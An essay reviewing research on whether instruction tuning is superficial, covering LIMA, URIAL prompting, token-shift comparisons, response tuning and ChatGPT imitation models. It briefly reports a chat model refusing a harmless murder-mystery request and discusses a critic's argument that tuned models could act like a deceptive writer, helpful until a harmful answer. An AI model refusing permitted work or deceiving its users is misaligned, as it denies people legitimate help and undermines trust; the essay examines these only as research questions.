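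This finding applies only to adding more questions of a kind the model had already seen, because every added example came from the same website and had passed the same filters. LIMA did not test whether 16 times as many examples from 16 times as many kinds of source would have improved the model. Data that varied is what a company with a large labelling budget would buy.

The grading scale is a second problem. ChatGPT was told to give a 5 to a response that was highly relevant, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organised, and a 6 only if it was also easy to read, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six descriptions mentions whether the response is true. If a model picks up format from a few examples, scores on a scale that rewards format would level off early, even if some other ability were still improving.

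### Thirty conversations

Each of LIMA's 1,000 examples was a single prompt and response, so its fine-tuning included no multi-turn conversations. The researchers tested it in ten live conversations and found its replies surprisingly coherent, often referring back to earlier turns. But in six of the ten, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges.

The LIMA researchers then wrote 10 conversations and adapted another 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on all 1,030 examples and repeated the test with the same opening prompts.

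| | Turns | Excellent | Acceptable | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 42 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| 1,030 examples | 46 | 35 | 10 | 1 |

Adding thirty conversations, a 3% increase in the number of examples, cut the failure rate from 36% to 2%. The researchers also compared whole conversations, and judged the new model significantly better in seven and tied in three. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model how people talk to one another, and Zhou and colleagues took the result as further evidence that the model already had the ability after pretraining. It is probably their best evidence, because such a small change in the data produced a large change in behaviour.

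However, this evidence comes from only ten conversations per model. The turns within a conversation are not independent, since one bad response can derail the next. The people who built the model also did the grading, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which version they were talking to.

The grades measured how well LIMA followed the conversation more than whether its answers were correct. In a sample conversation with the first version, the user asked for an essay about watching Apollo 11 land. LIMA wrote that it would have loved to see Neil Armstrong take his famous first step, but a paragraph later it described Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before him.

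Early versions of LIMA also could not reliably produce structured documents, such as a bullet-point summary of an article or a text with a given list of parts. After the researchers added six training examples with such requirements, LIMA could write a marketing plan under the five headings a user specified, although no training example contained a marketing plan.

A handful of examples could teach the model a format it lacked, but someone first had to notice the gap. The thousand examples came from several rounds of trying the model and filling such gaps, and the count does not reflect that work. Zhou and colleagues named the mental effort of constructing such examples as the main limitation and said it would be hard to scale up. They added that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response.

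### The objections on LessWrong

The LessWrong critic had hoped the hypothesis was true. If it were, a developer could perhaps build a safe and competent question-answering system by pretraining on the whole internet and then tuning on a curated set of safe, competent answers. Tuning on alignment research might produce an automated alignment researcher. After reading the results, the critic called the paper "straightforwardly misleading" and raised seven objections.

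Several of the critic's objections are about measurement. Users want to know whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write code that meets a specification, and the critic considered a crowd worker's preference a bad proxy for that. Zhou and colleagues had reported no standard benchmark. The critic found this so unusual that they went through the whole bibliography to make sure. LIMA's published results also included few other measurements. The critic cited a rule from John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, which is to assume that an experiment does not measure what its designers intend and to include many other measurements.

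One commenter thought this was overstated, arguing that human evaluation is probably better than most benchmarks because benchmark questions leak into training data and some are badly made. Another said that two tests on the critic's list, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), measure capability, which alignment training was very unlikely to improve. The critic agreed and said the tests were only examples of using a standard measure where one exists.

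The commenter's point arguably supports the hypothesis, which predicts that tuning won't change the capability a model gained in pretraining. But it isn't a good reason to leave out the benchmarks, since running them would have tested that prediction directly. The commenter also doubted that MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which a language model chooses actions in text-based scenarios, measured ethics in general. One of its creators replied that it covers deception, killing and several forms of power, though not a model that only pretends to be aligned.

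The objection about ties is the one that has held up best. To remove them, the critic assumed that the strength of an evaluator's preference follows a normal distribution and that evaluators report a tie when it is close to zero. If LIMA wins a share $w$ of the comparisons and loses a share $l$, its share without ties is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w) + \Phi^{-1}(1-l)}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives LIMA 29% against GPT-4 and 34% against Claude, slightly more than simply dropping the ties does. A commenter answered that GPT-4 was the best model anyone could use, and that competing with it at all was a much harder test than beating models built with similar resources. That is fair to LIMA as an engineering result. It does little for the claim in the paper that competing with the state of the art "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

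The critic also argued that RLHF was meant to make harmful, false or abusive outputs rarer, not to win preference tests. A chatbot that is slightly more helpful than its rival but abuses its users 10% of the time is the worse chatbot, yet it could still win in LIMA's main study. That example is sound, but the critic's account of RLHF's purpose is inaccurate, because Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on labellers' preferences both to train InstructGPT and to evaluate it.

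The critic applied security expert Bruce Schneier's law to the safety test: anyone can design a lock that they cannot pick themselves. The researchers had written most of the risky prompts, so the result reflects their skill at breaking models as much as LIMA's resistance. They could have addressed this by giving the same 30 prompts to the five other systems whose responses they already had for the main test, and publishing the set as a benchmark. The critic guessed that this would have taken two to five hours.

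The critic's last objection, offered as a personal opinion, is that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including deceptive ones. A deceptive writer can give a thousand helpful answers and then a harmful one, so the tuning data fits a deceptive writer as well as an honest one. The critic thought RLHF could avoid this problem in theory, because it trains the model to do something other than predict text.

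A commenter called this a non sequitur, since the hypothesis was never that tuning would *ensure* safe responses. The critic replied that the corollary was a claim about sufficient tuning, and that if the corollary was false, so was the hypothesis. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues might have meant a much lower standard, under which safe responses 80% of the time would be sufficient.

Another participant thought people were using "alignment" for two different standards of reliability. A developer might call a model 99.7% aligned if 99.7% of its responses are good. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, that rate would be horrifying, because the system would probably fail within a few hundred questions. A much stricter standard would be a 99.7% chance that the system is safe on every input it will ever receive. LIMA provides only a small amount of evidence, all of it about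 the share of responses that are good.

### What later experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested whether LIMA's careful selection was necessary. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples, without checking their quality. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B, a successor to the model used in LIMA's smaller tests, one on these examples and one on LIMA's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 28.3%. Most of the long examples got only 3.5 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 graded their quality, so an earlier project that filtered Alpaca by such grades would have excluded them.

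They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. These are the resulting win rates.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca (52,000) | 2.74% | 3.90% | 3.42% |
| LIMA (1,000) | 2.74% | 5.64% | 6.76% |
| Longest Alpaca responses (1,000) | 3.16% | 4.80% | 7.13% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-3.5 (1,000) | 6.00% | 8.44% | 11.74% |

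LIMA's thousand examples did at least as well as 52,000 from Alpaca on all three base models, so that part of the original result held. The longest Alpaca responses beat LIMA's set on two of the three models, and on all three after GPT-3.5 had improved the responses' style and detail. Llama 2 7B trained on this rewritten set beat Meta's chat version of the model, which scored 4.96% after training on 27,000 demonstrations and 3 million comparisons.

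Language models used as judges tend to prefer long answers, which could explain why a method that selects for length does well. Zhao and colleagues tested this in several ways, including forcing the competing models to write more and asking people to compare the longest-response model with the full-Alpaca one while ignoring length. People preferred the longest-response model in 71% of 425 comparisons. LIMA's training responses were on average more than twice as long as that model's, so length alone can't explain the result.

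If this is right, a thousand examples can be enough even when people don't write or select them one by one. Even so, the models trained on LIMA's data in the table won less than 7% of comparisons with a strong commercial model of the next generation.

The results of comparisons like these can depend on the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, trained Llama 2 7B on each of these thousand-example sets under 16 settings, combining two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes. The longest Alpaca responses won on all three test sets under five settings, and LIMA's examples did under two others. The settings mattered more than the data. On one test set of 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA's examples beat another trained on the same examples under different settings by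 146 to 27.

LIMA's examples and the longest Alpaca responses both gave the best results with 15 passes, the number Zhou and colleagues had used. Moon and colleagues listed ten earlier configurations for training this base model on 1,000 examples, and seven of them had stopped after three passes. Too little training therefore probably explains some of the disappointing results for small datasets. With the best settings Moon and colleagues found, the longest Alpaca responses still did slightly better than LIMA's examples.

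Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test on newer base models the same year. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, they trained 1,070 models from 12 base models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In their main experiment, they cut every dataset to 1,000 examples so that differences in size would not affect the results. Models trained on LIMA's examples did not do substantially better than those trained on random selections from Alpaca and UltraChat, two model-written datasets.

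Harada and colleagues also compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 on three of the base models, and found no consistent advantage in accuracy for the larger number. The best predictor of improvement was how well the base model could already predict the training text. That fits the idea that tuning draws on what pretraining has taught, though most of their benchmarks measured knowledge, mathematics or code, and only two measured how well a model follows instructions. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, and they left open whether larger ones behave the same way.

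The clearest counterexample comes from multilingual work. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) translated LIMA's 1,030 examples into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and also used a dataset with 64,000 ChatGPT-written responses per language. Their 7-billion-parameter base model, whose pretraining text was only about 42% English, did better when tuned on all of the larger dataset than on a LIMA-sized sample of it. They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not hold in general.

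This may instead show where the claim holds. Zhou and colleagues had claimed only that a small set is enough for a *strong* pretrained model, and a small model whose training was spread over many languages may not be one. Testing a much larger model could have settled the question. Weber and colleagues did train Mixtral, which combines eight networks, each about the size of the small model, but training it on the large dataset would have taken too much computation, so they could not tell whether it needed that much data.

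How well LIMA's examples work also depends on the task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's set with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, and the task-specific models did much better on mathematics and multi-step questions.

*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that researchers still disagreed about how much data instruction tuning needs, and that most favoured large datasets. Both sides agreed that the quality of the base model and the diversity of the examples matter. More recent work has mostly tried to select a good subset automatically. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of a dataset beat those trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. The best selection method depended on the test, so there may be no single best set of a thousand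 examples.

LIMA's result is now taught as a rule. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the small dataset as a way to improve generalisation and reduce the risk of bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "The LIMA Principle" and lists four requirements, including multi-turn dialogue, factually accurate responses and no overlap with evaluation benchmarks. LIMA's original thousand examples contained no dialogue, and Zhou and colleagues selected most answers using votes and style filters, without separately testing their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had to drop HellaSwag from their evaluation because LIMA's training data included some of its examples.

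## The case for no tuning at all: URIAL's three examples in a prompt

If instruction tuning mainly teaches a model which format to answer in, a prompt that shows the format should be able to do the same without changing the weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using a fixed prompt with three worked examples, a method they called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). On two of their three base models, URIAL scored higher than the developer's own tuned chat version.

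The method relies on in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt steer a model without any training. Lin and colleagues had reason to expect that three examples might be enough, because they had compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time and found that the two seldom differed.

### Looking up the tuned model's words

The comparison starts with a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, and a query $q$. The tuned model writes a response by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The researchers then go back through the response one position at a time. At position $t$, they give the base model the query and everything the tuned model had written up to that point,

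$$x_t = (q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

and the base model ranks every token in its vocabulary by how probable it is as the next one. The rank of $o_t$, the token that the tuned model chose, is the base rank $\eta$. Lin and colleagues sorted positions into three kinds.

| Position | Base rank of the chosen token | Share of positions | In a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | $\eta = 1$ | 77.7% | 155 |
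| Marginal | $\eta = 2$ or $3$ | 14.5% | 29 |
| Shifted | $\eta > 3$ | 7.8% | 16 |

The shares are averages over 1,000 queries. The first two rows add up to the often-quoted 92.2% of tokens that were among the base model's top three choices. Similarly few positions shifted in two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which the tuned model had learned from demonstrations without RLHF.

One of the queries was who created Superman. After writing "two American comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model ranked "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%. The position is therefore marginal, although either word would have been fine.

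The tokens that shifted most often included polite openings such as "Hello" and "Thank", words that introduced a list or a closing reminder, and words for refusing or qualifying, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "However". Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. In a response about a dog breed, for example, the base model would also have chosen the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length. The differences shrank after the first few tokens of a response.

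Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches a model the style of an AI assistant, and the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model. They considered this direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA's thousand examples had supported only indirectly.

### Whether a few changed words are superficial

The comparison is good evidence that base models already hold the facts, but weaker evidence that the changes are superficial. This is partly because the base model only continues text that the tuned model has already written, rather than writing the answer itself. For example, few surnames could plausibly follow "created by Jerry".

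If the base model generated text on its own, it would soon diverge from the tuned model. If it had a 77.7% chance of agreeing with the tuned model at each position, independently of the others, it would match all of the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10}$). Even that figure is probably too high, because the opening tokens shift more than the rest. The method especially favors the base model on problems that need several steps. When the base model predicts the final number, it already has the tuned model's working in its context, so it may agree with an answer that it could not have worked out itself.

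The format of the prompt also gave the base model some help. Lin and colleagues put the query and the response under separate headings, which already suggests a question and its answer. Such cues can matter a lot. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), base models put about 90% of their probability on the tokens that expressed a decision when the prompt ended in a structured pattern, and less than 10% when it ended in ordinary text.

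Counting tokens also treats every token as equally important. A 200-token answer has about 16 shifted positions, and if one of them is the "cannot" in "I cannot help with that", the user gets a refusal. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a chess analogy in which a weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which of its moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

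Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give an example in which a word problem asks for the total cost of some pastries. Llama-2-chat correctly adds 204, 160 and 330 dollars to get 694. Given everything the tuned model had written before the total, the base model's top choice for the first digit was 8 instead of 6, so it would have got the sum wrong. If 6 was the base model's second or third choice, the position would not count as shifted under Lin and colleagues' definitions.

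*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reports a stronger test, in which a group at Alibaba swapped tokens between models. The group compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, training left the base model's probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The group then let the base model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which was enough to recover the accuracy gained from training. Putting a similarly small fraction of the base model's choices into the trained model's text lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

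Those few tokens made the difference between right and wrong solutions, which is hard to describe as style. But *Sparse but Critical* also found that the training mostly moved probability between tokens to which the base model already gave high probability, and seldom introduced new ones. Together, these findings fit the claim that capabilities come from pretraining, but not the claim that later training only teaches a format. The original comparison by Lin and colleagues cannot separate the two claims. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also differs from instruction tuning, which changed the probabilities at considerably more positions when *Sparse but Critical* tested it on the same base model.

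### The prompt and its scores

URIAL's standard prompt is 1,011 tokens long, or 671 words. It starts with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, adapted from Meta's instructions for Llama-2-chat, followed by three example queries with answers. The first query asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer refuses to help, expresses sympathy and suggests talking to someone or going to the police. The second asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy. The answers to these two open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with an offer of more help. Lin and colleagues took this style from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The user's query goes at the end of the prompt.

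Lin and colleagues evaluated this on 1,000 instructions, drawn mostly from existing test sets. GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to the other 200, which were harmful requests, on safety. The averages over all six aspects are below. The plain template has two headings and no examples.

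| Base model | Plain template | URIAL, three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On Llama-2-7b, URIAL scored lower than Meta's chat version and Vicuna, which was tuned on demonstrations and scored 4.46. Most of the gap to Meta's version came from safety, where URIAL got 4.29 and the chat model a perfect 5.00. A longer prompt with eight examples raised URIAL's safety score to 4.97 but lowered its scores on the other five aspects, so the average only rose to 4.37. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning may matter less when the base model is strong. The results point that way, but they cover only three base models.

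The style of the examples seems to matter more than their relevance. On Llama-2-7b, a prompt with a few plainly written examples scored 3.18. Choosing the examples most similar to each query from 800,000 instruction-response pairs raised the score to 3.72, but URIAL scored 4.33 with the same three examples for every query. The comparison doesn't fully isolate style, because URIAL's prompt also included general instructions and an example of a refusal, and the plain prompt did very badly on safety.

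Two of the six aspects, clarity and engagement, are largely about presentation. URIAL on Llama-2-70b scored higher than GPT-4 for engagement (4.85 versus about 4.6) but lower for factuality (4.65 versus 4.90), a difference that an average of the six aspects hides.

GPT-4's scoring could also be lenient. Llama-2-70b-chat refused a request for a creative twist for a murder mystery, on the grounds that it could not promote harmful activities. URIAL on the same base model produced ten twists, six of which began "The killer is revealed to be someone who". The last five of those six differed only in what people had previously thought the killer was, such as a witness, a suspect or a red herring. The list was certainly more useful than a refusal, but GPT-4 gave it 5 out of 5 on every aspect, including depth, despite the repetition.

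Human annotators saw less of a difference. In a comparison of 100 examples, they preferred URIAL to Mistral's tuned model 20.0% of the time, preferred the tuned model 8.9% of the time, and rated the other 71.1% as ties. On Llama-2-70b, they preferred URIAL 16.5% of the time and the chat model 8.4% of the time, with 75.1% ties. These results are better evidence that URIAL matched the tuned models on such prompts than that it beat them.

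Lin and colleagues reported that URIAL was weak on code and mathematics, and they did not recommend it in place of tuning for those tasks or for agents. Chen and colleagues later measured this weakness on questions with definite answers. On grade-school mathematics, the URIAL prompt raised Llama-2-7b's accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version reached 23.0%. The prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.6% to 17.7%, while the chat version reached 32.4%.

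They also tried to measure how much of the tuning is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They kept the rest of Llama-2-7b fixed and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. Accuracy in mathematics rose to 14.0%, a gain a little over half as large as the chat model's. The share of TruthfulQA responses that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 66%, close to the chat model's 68%, while URIAL reached only 41%. So URIAL misses much of even what this definition counts as superficial. But the definition is debatable, because changing the last layer can alter any token, including a digit or a name.

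### A wider test of prompting

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who had also trained models on Alpaca's longest responses, tested URIAL more widely in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They compared nine base models prompted with URIAL with the official tuned versions, and obtained access to the base version of GPT-4 from OpenAI. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

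| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
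| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only on Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, the same two models it had won on in the original evaluation. Averaged over both turns, it lost on all nine models. The gap was largest for GPT-4, where URIAL scored 6.50 and the tuned version 8.99, although Lin and colleagues' conclusion implies a small gap for a very strong base model. One possible reason is that developers had become better at tuning since the first Mistral and Llama-2 models. If so, URIAL's early wins reflect the quality of the tuned models of 2023 as much as the effectiveness of prompting.

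Lin and colleagues had found URIAL weak in code and mathematics, but the gap extended to other subjects. On Llama-3-70B, URIAL trailed badly in coding, scoring 4.35 to the tuned model's 7.85. With GPT-4, among the eight categories, the gap was smallest in mathematics, 5.98 to 6.80, and largest in the humanities, 5.93 to 9.95.

A simpler explanation for the poor follow-up answers is that none of URIAL's examples has a second turn. LIMA had a similar weakness until its researchers added 30 conversations. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B v0.2's rose by only 0.13. Adding three more two-turn examples brought the scores to 6.71 for Llama and 6.31 for Mistral, still about a point below the tuned versions.

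Zhao and colleagues also studied why the prompt works, and found that the decoding settings were part of the reason. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, and a penalty on repeating tokens. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A base model does much worse when it samples tokens more randomly, while the tuned model scored about the same under every setting Zhao and colleagues tried. This suggests that one effect of tuning is to make a model reliable when its output is partly random.

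However, MT-Bench may understate what the examples add. The settings alone could produce an acceptable answer, but examples made the judge more likely to prefer it to a strong rival's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the same base model with the same settings won 2.92% of comparisons without examples and 8.22% with URIAL. With three random examples from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 model-written examples, it won 12.50%.

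The general instructions at the top of the prompt made no clear difference. The answers in the examples mattered most, as the first-turn scores for different versions of the three examples show.

| What the prompt contained | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
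| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Three answers with no questions worked almost as well as the complete examples. Evidently, the base models only needed examples of what an answer looks like, not of how it relates to its question. But pairing questions with the wrong answers made performance noticeably worse, so the models do use the questions when they are included. With six examples instead of three, swapping the answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13.

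Long prompts did not close the gap to the tuned models. Scores rose with the first 10 to 30 examples from SkillMix and then levelled off, even with 250 examples in the prompt. Choosing the examples helped more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two further examples brought it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. Some of the gain may be specific to MT-Bench, because they selected the examples by their effect on that test. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the improvement was smaller and less regular.

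These comparisons are all with official chat models, which were trained on far more than three examples. To compare the methods on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues either put SkillMix examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on the same number of them. For Mistral-7B v0.2, first-turn scores were nearly the same up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning scored higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompts. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn throughout, even though SkillMix examples have only one turn.

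In this experiment, fine-tuning worked surprisingly well with as few as three examples. The models did not overfit, and for Mistral, fine-tuning on three examples worked about as well as putting three in the prompt, so prompting is not the only method that can work with so little data. The examples were long, polished responses by GPT-4 Turbo, and a second, lower-quality dataset gave significantly worse results with both methods.

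### Tuning on answers, poems and chess games

Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford asked whether the training data has to show instruction following at all. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo, on data that seemed unfit for the purpose. Instruction data in pretraining would make the results less surprising, and OLMo's developers had not intentionally included any. The researchers compared each tuned model with the same base model tuned normally on LIMA's 1,030 examples. A length-adjusted win rate of 50% would mean the unusual data worked just as well.

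The first method, response tuning, leaves the instruction blank and trains the model on LIMA's responses alone. In normal instruction tuning, a model learns the probability of a response given an instruction, $p(y \mid x)$, but in response tuning it can learn only $p(y)$, or what good responses look like in general. Llama-2-7B tuned this way won 43.3% of comparisons and OLMo won 43.7%, up from 2.4% and 4.7% before tuning.

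Some of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which might have taught the models the connection between question and response. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find and rewrite these 99 responses, and OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43%. Replacing the user and assistant labels in the training format with the letters A and B lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate by less than two points.

They suggested that base models already know which response belongs to which instruction, but consider all good responses improbable compared with other ways of continuing the text. To test this, they took pairs of instructions and checked whether

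$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

where response′ is a good response to the other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher 80.4% of the time, and the version tuned on LIMA did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would give 50%. Tuning had not improved this ability at all, which is some of the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, though telling a relevant response from an irrelevant one is a long way from writing a correct one.

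If a model only needs to learn what good responses look like, training it on the wrong kind of response should fail. In the second method, single-task finetuning, Hewitt and colleagues trained each model on one narrow kind of text and tested it on general instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
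| Mathematics word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Four of the five datasets made both models follow general instructions much more often. When asked for a recipe, a model trained only on poems did not answer in verse. The style of the training data appeared mostly when a request resembled that data, though small traces appeared elsewhere, such as the row of hash signs that ended the mathematics solutions. The exception was the chess dataset. A model trained on it answered almost everything with a list of moves. When asked how US states got their names, one of the other models followed the instruction but invented the history, writing that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent and Georgia after the King of Georgia.

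The third method involves no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a small set of rules that gives every token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$, and combined it with the base model's probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of +1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. The first rule raises the score of the marker that ends the text as the response gets longer, so by the hundredth token the score is +6 and stopping has about 400 times its original weight. The second changes 15 tokens by a fixed amount everywhere. It favours those used for lists and headings, for example, and penalises "I" and "We", with which the base model tended to start unwarranted refusals. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from every token that the response has already used.

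With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than with any of the single-task datasets. Removing the ending rule cut this to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule to 14.3%, and removing the fixed changes to 16.3%. The rules somewhat resemble the decoding settings that Zhao and colleagues found so important, since both discourage repetition. None of the rules depends on what the user asked. This partly answers the chess objection, because at least part of the change from base model to assistant is simple as well as small.

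The opponent, Llama 2 7B tuned on LIMA's examples, was not a strong assistant. It had rarely beaten GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments with Alpaca's longest responses. The rules still lost to it three times out of four, even after their designers had adjusted them by hand on 56 other instructions.

From these results, Hewitt and colleagues warned that a base model tuned for one job, such as writing Python, may also answer general requests that nobody considered during development. They advised developers to run the same safety tests on such a model as they would on a general-purpose chatbot.

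## The case that small datasets teach style and not competence

Critics of small datasets argue that a thousand examples teach a base model to write the kind of answer an assistant gives, but don't improve the facts or reasoning in it. The tuned model that invented a history for the names of the US states is a good example. Critics also argue that preference tests overrate such models, because judges notice the style at once but have to work to find the errors.

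### Copies of ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that imitated ChatGPT. It appeared in May 2023, the same month as LIMA, when many groups were tuning open base models on ChatGPT's responses. Some reported that their models had nearly caught up, and Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

The researchers built their own copies from three base models, the largest of which was LLaMA 13B. Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The largest amount is roughly 200 times the text in LIMA's thousand responses, so the results are not limited to small datasets.

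About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each response. They rated about 70% of the best copy's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 also counts ties. The test left out code and other languages because crowd workers could not review them reliably. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the trends were the same, although it favored ChatGPT's slightly more.

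The copies did no better than the base models on benchmarks with definite answers, and some of their scores were lower. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on exam questions, short Python programs and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics Wikipedia covers. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on broad ChatGPT data | Tuned on similar questions |
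|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Researchers gave ChatGPT ten real questions with answers and had it generate 6,000 more in the same style. Training LLaMA 13B on these closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT, while training it on the far larger broad dataset widened the gap.

The copies did learn to sound like ChatGPT. To measure this, the researchers compared the copies' responses with ChatGPT's, and compared two ChatGPT responses to each prompt with each other.

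| Similarity to ChatGPT's response | Base model | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT had adopted its authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, and by 150 million they used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT did. In one example, a user asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. ChatGPT and the best imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the researchers judged the imitation model's answer completely inaccurate. A crowd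 worker without training in the subject would have had trouble telling the two answers apart.

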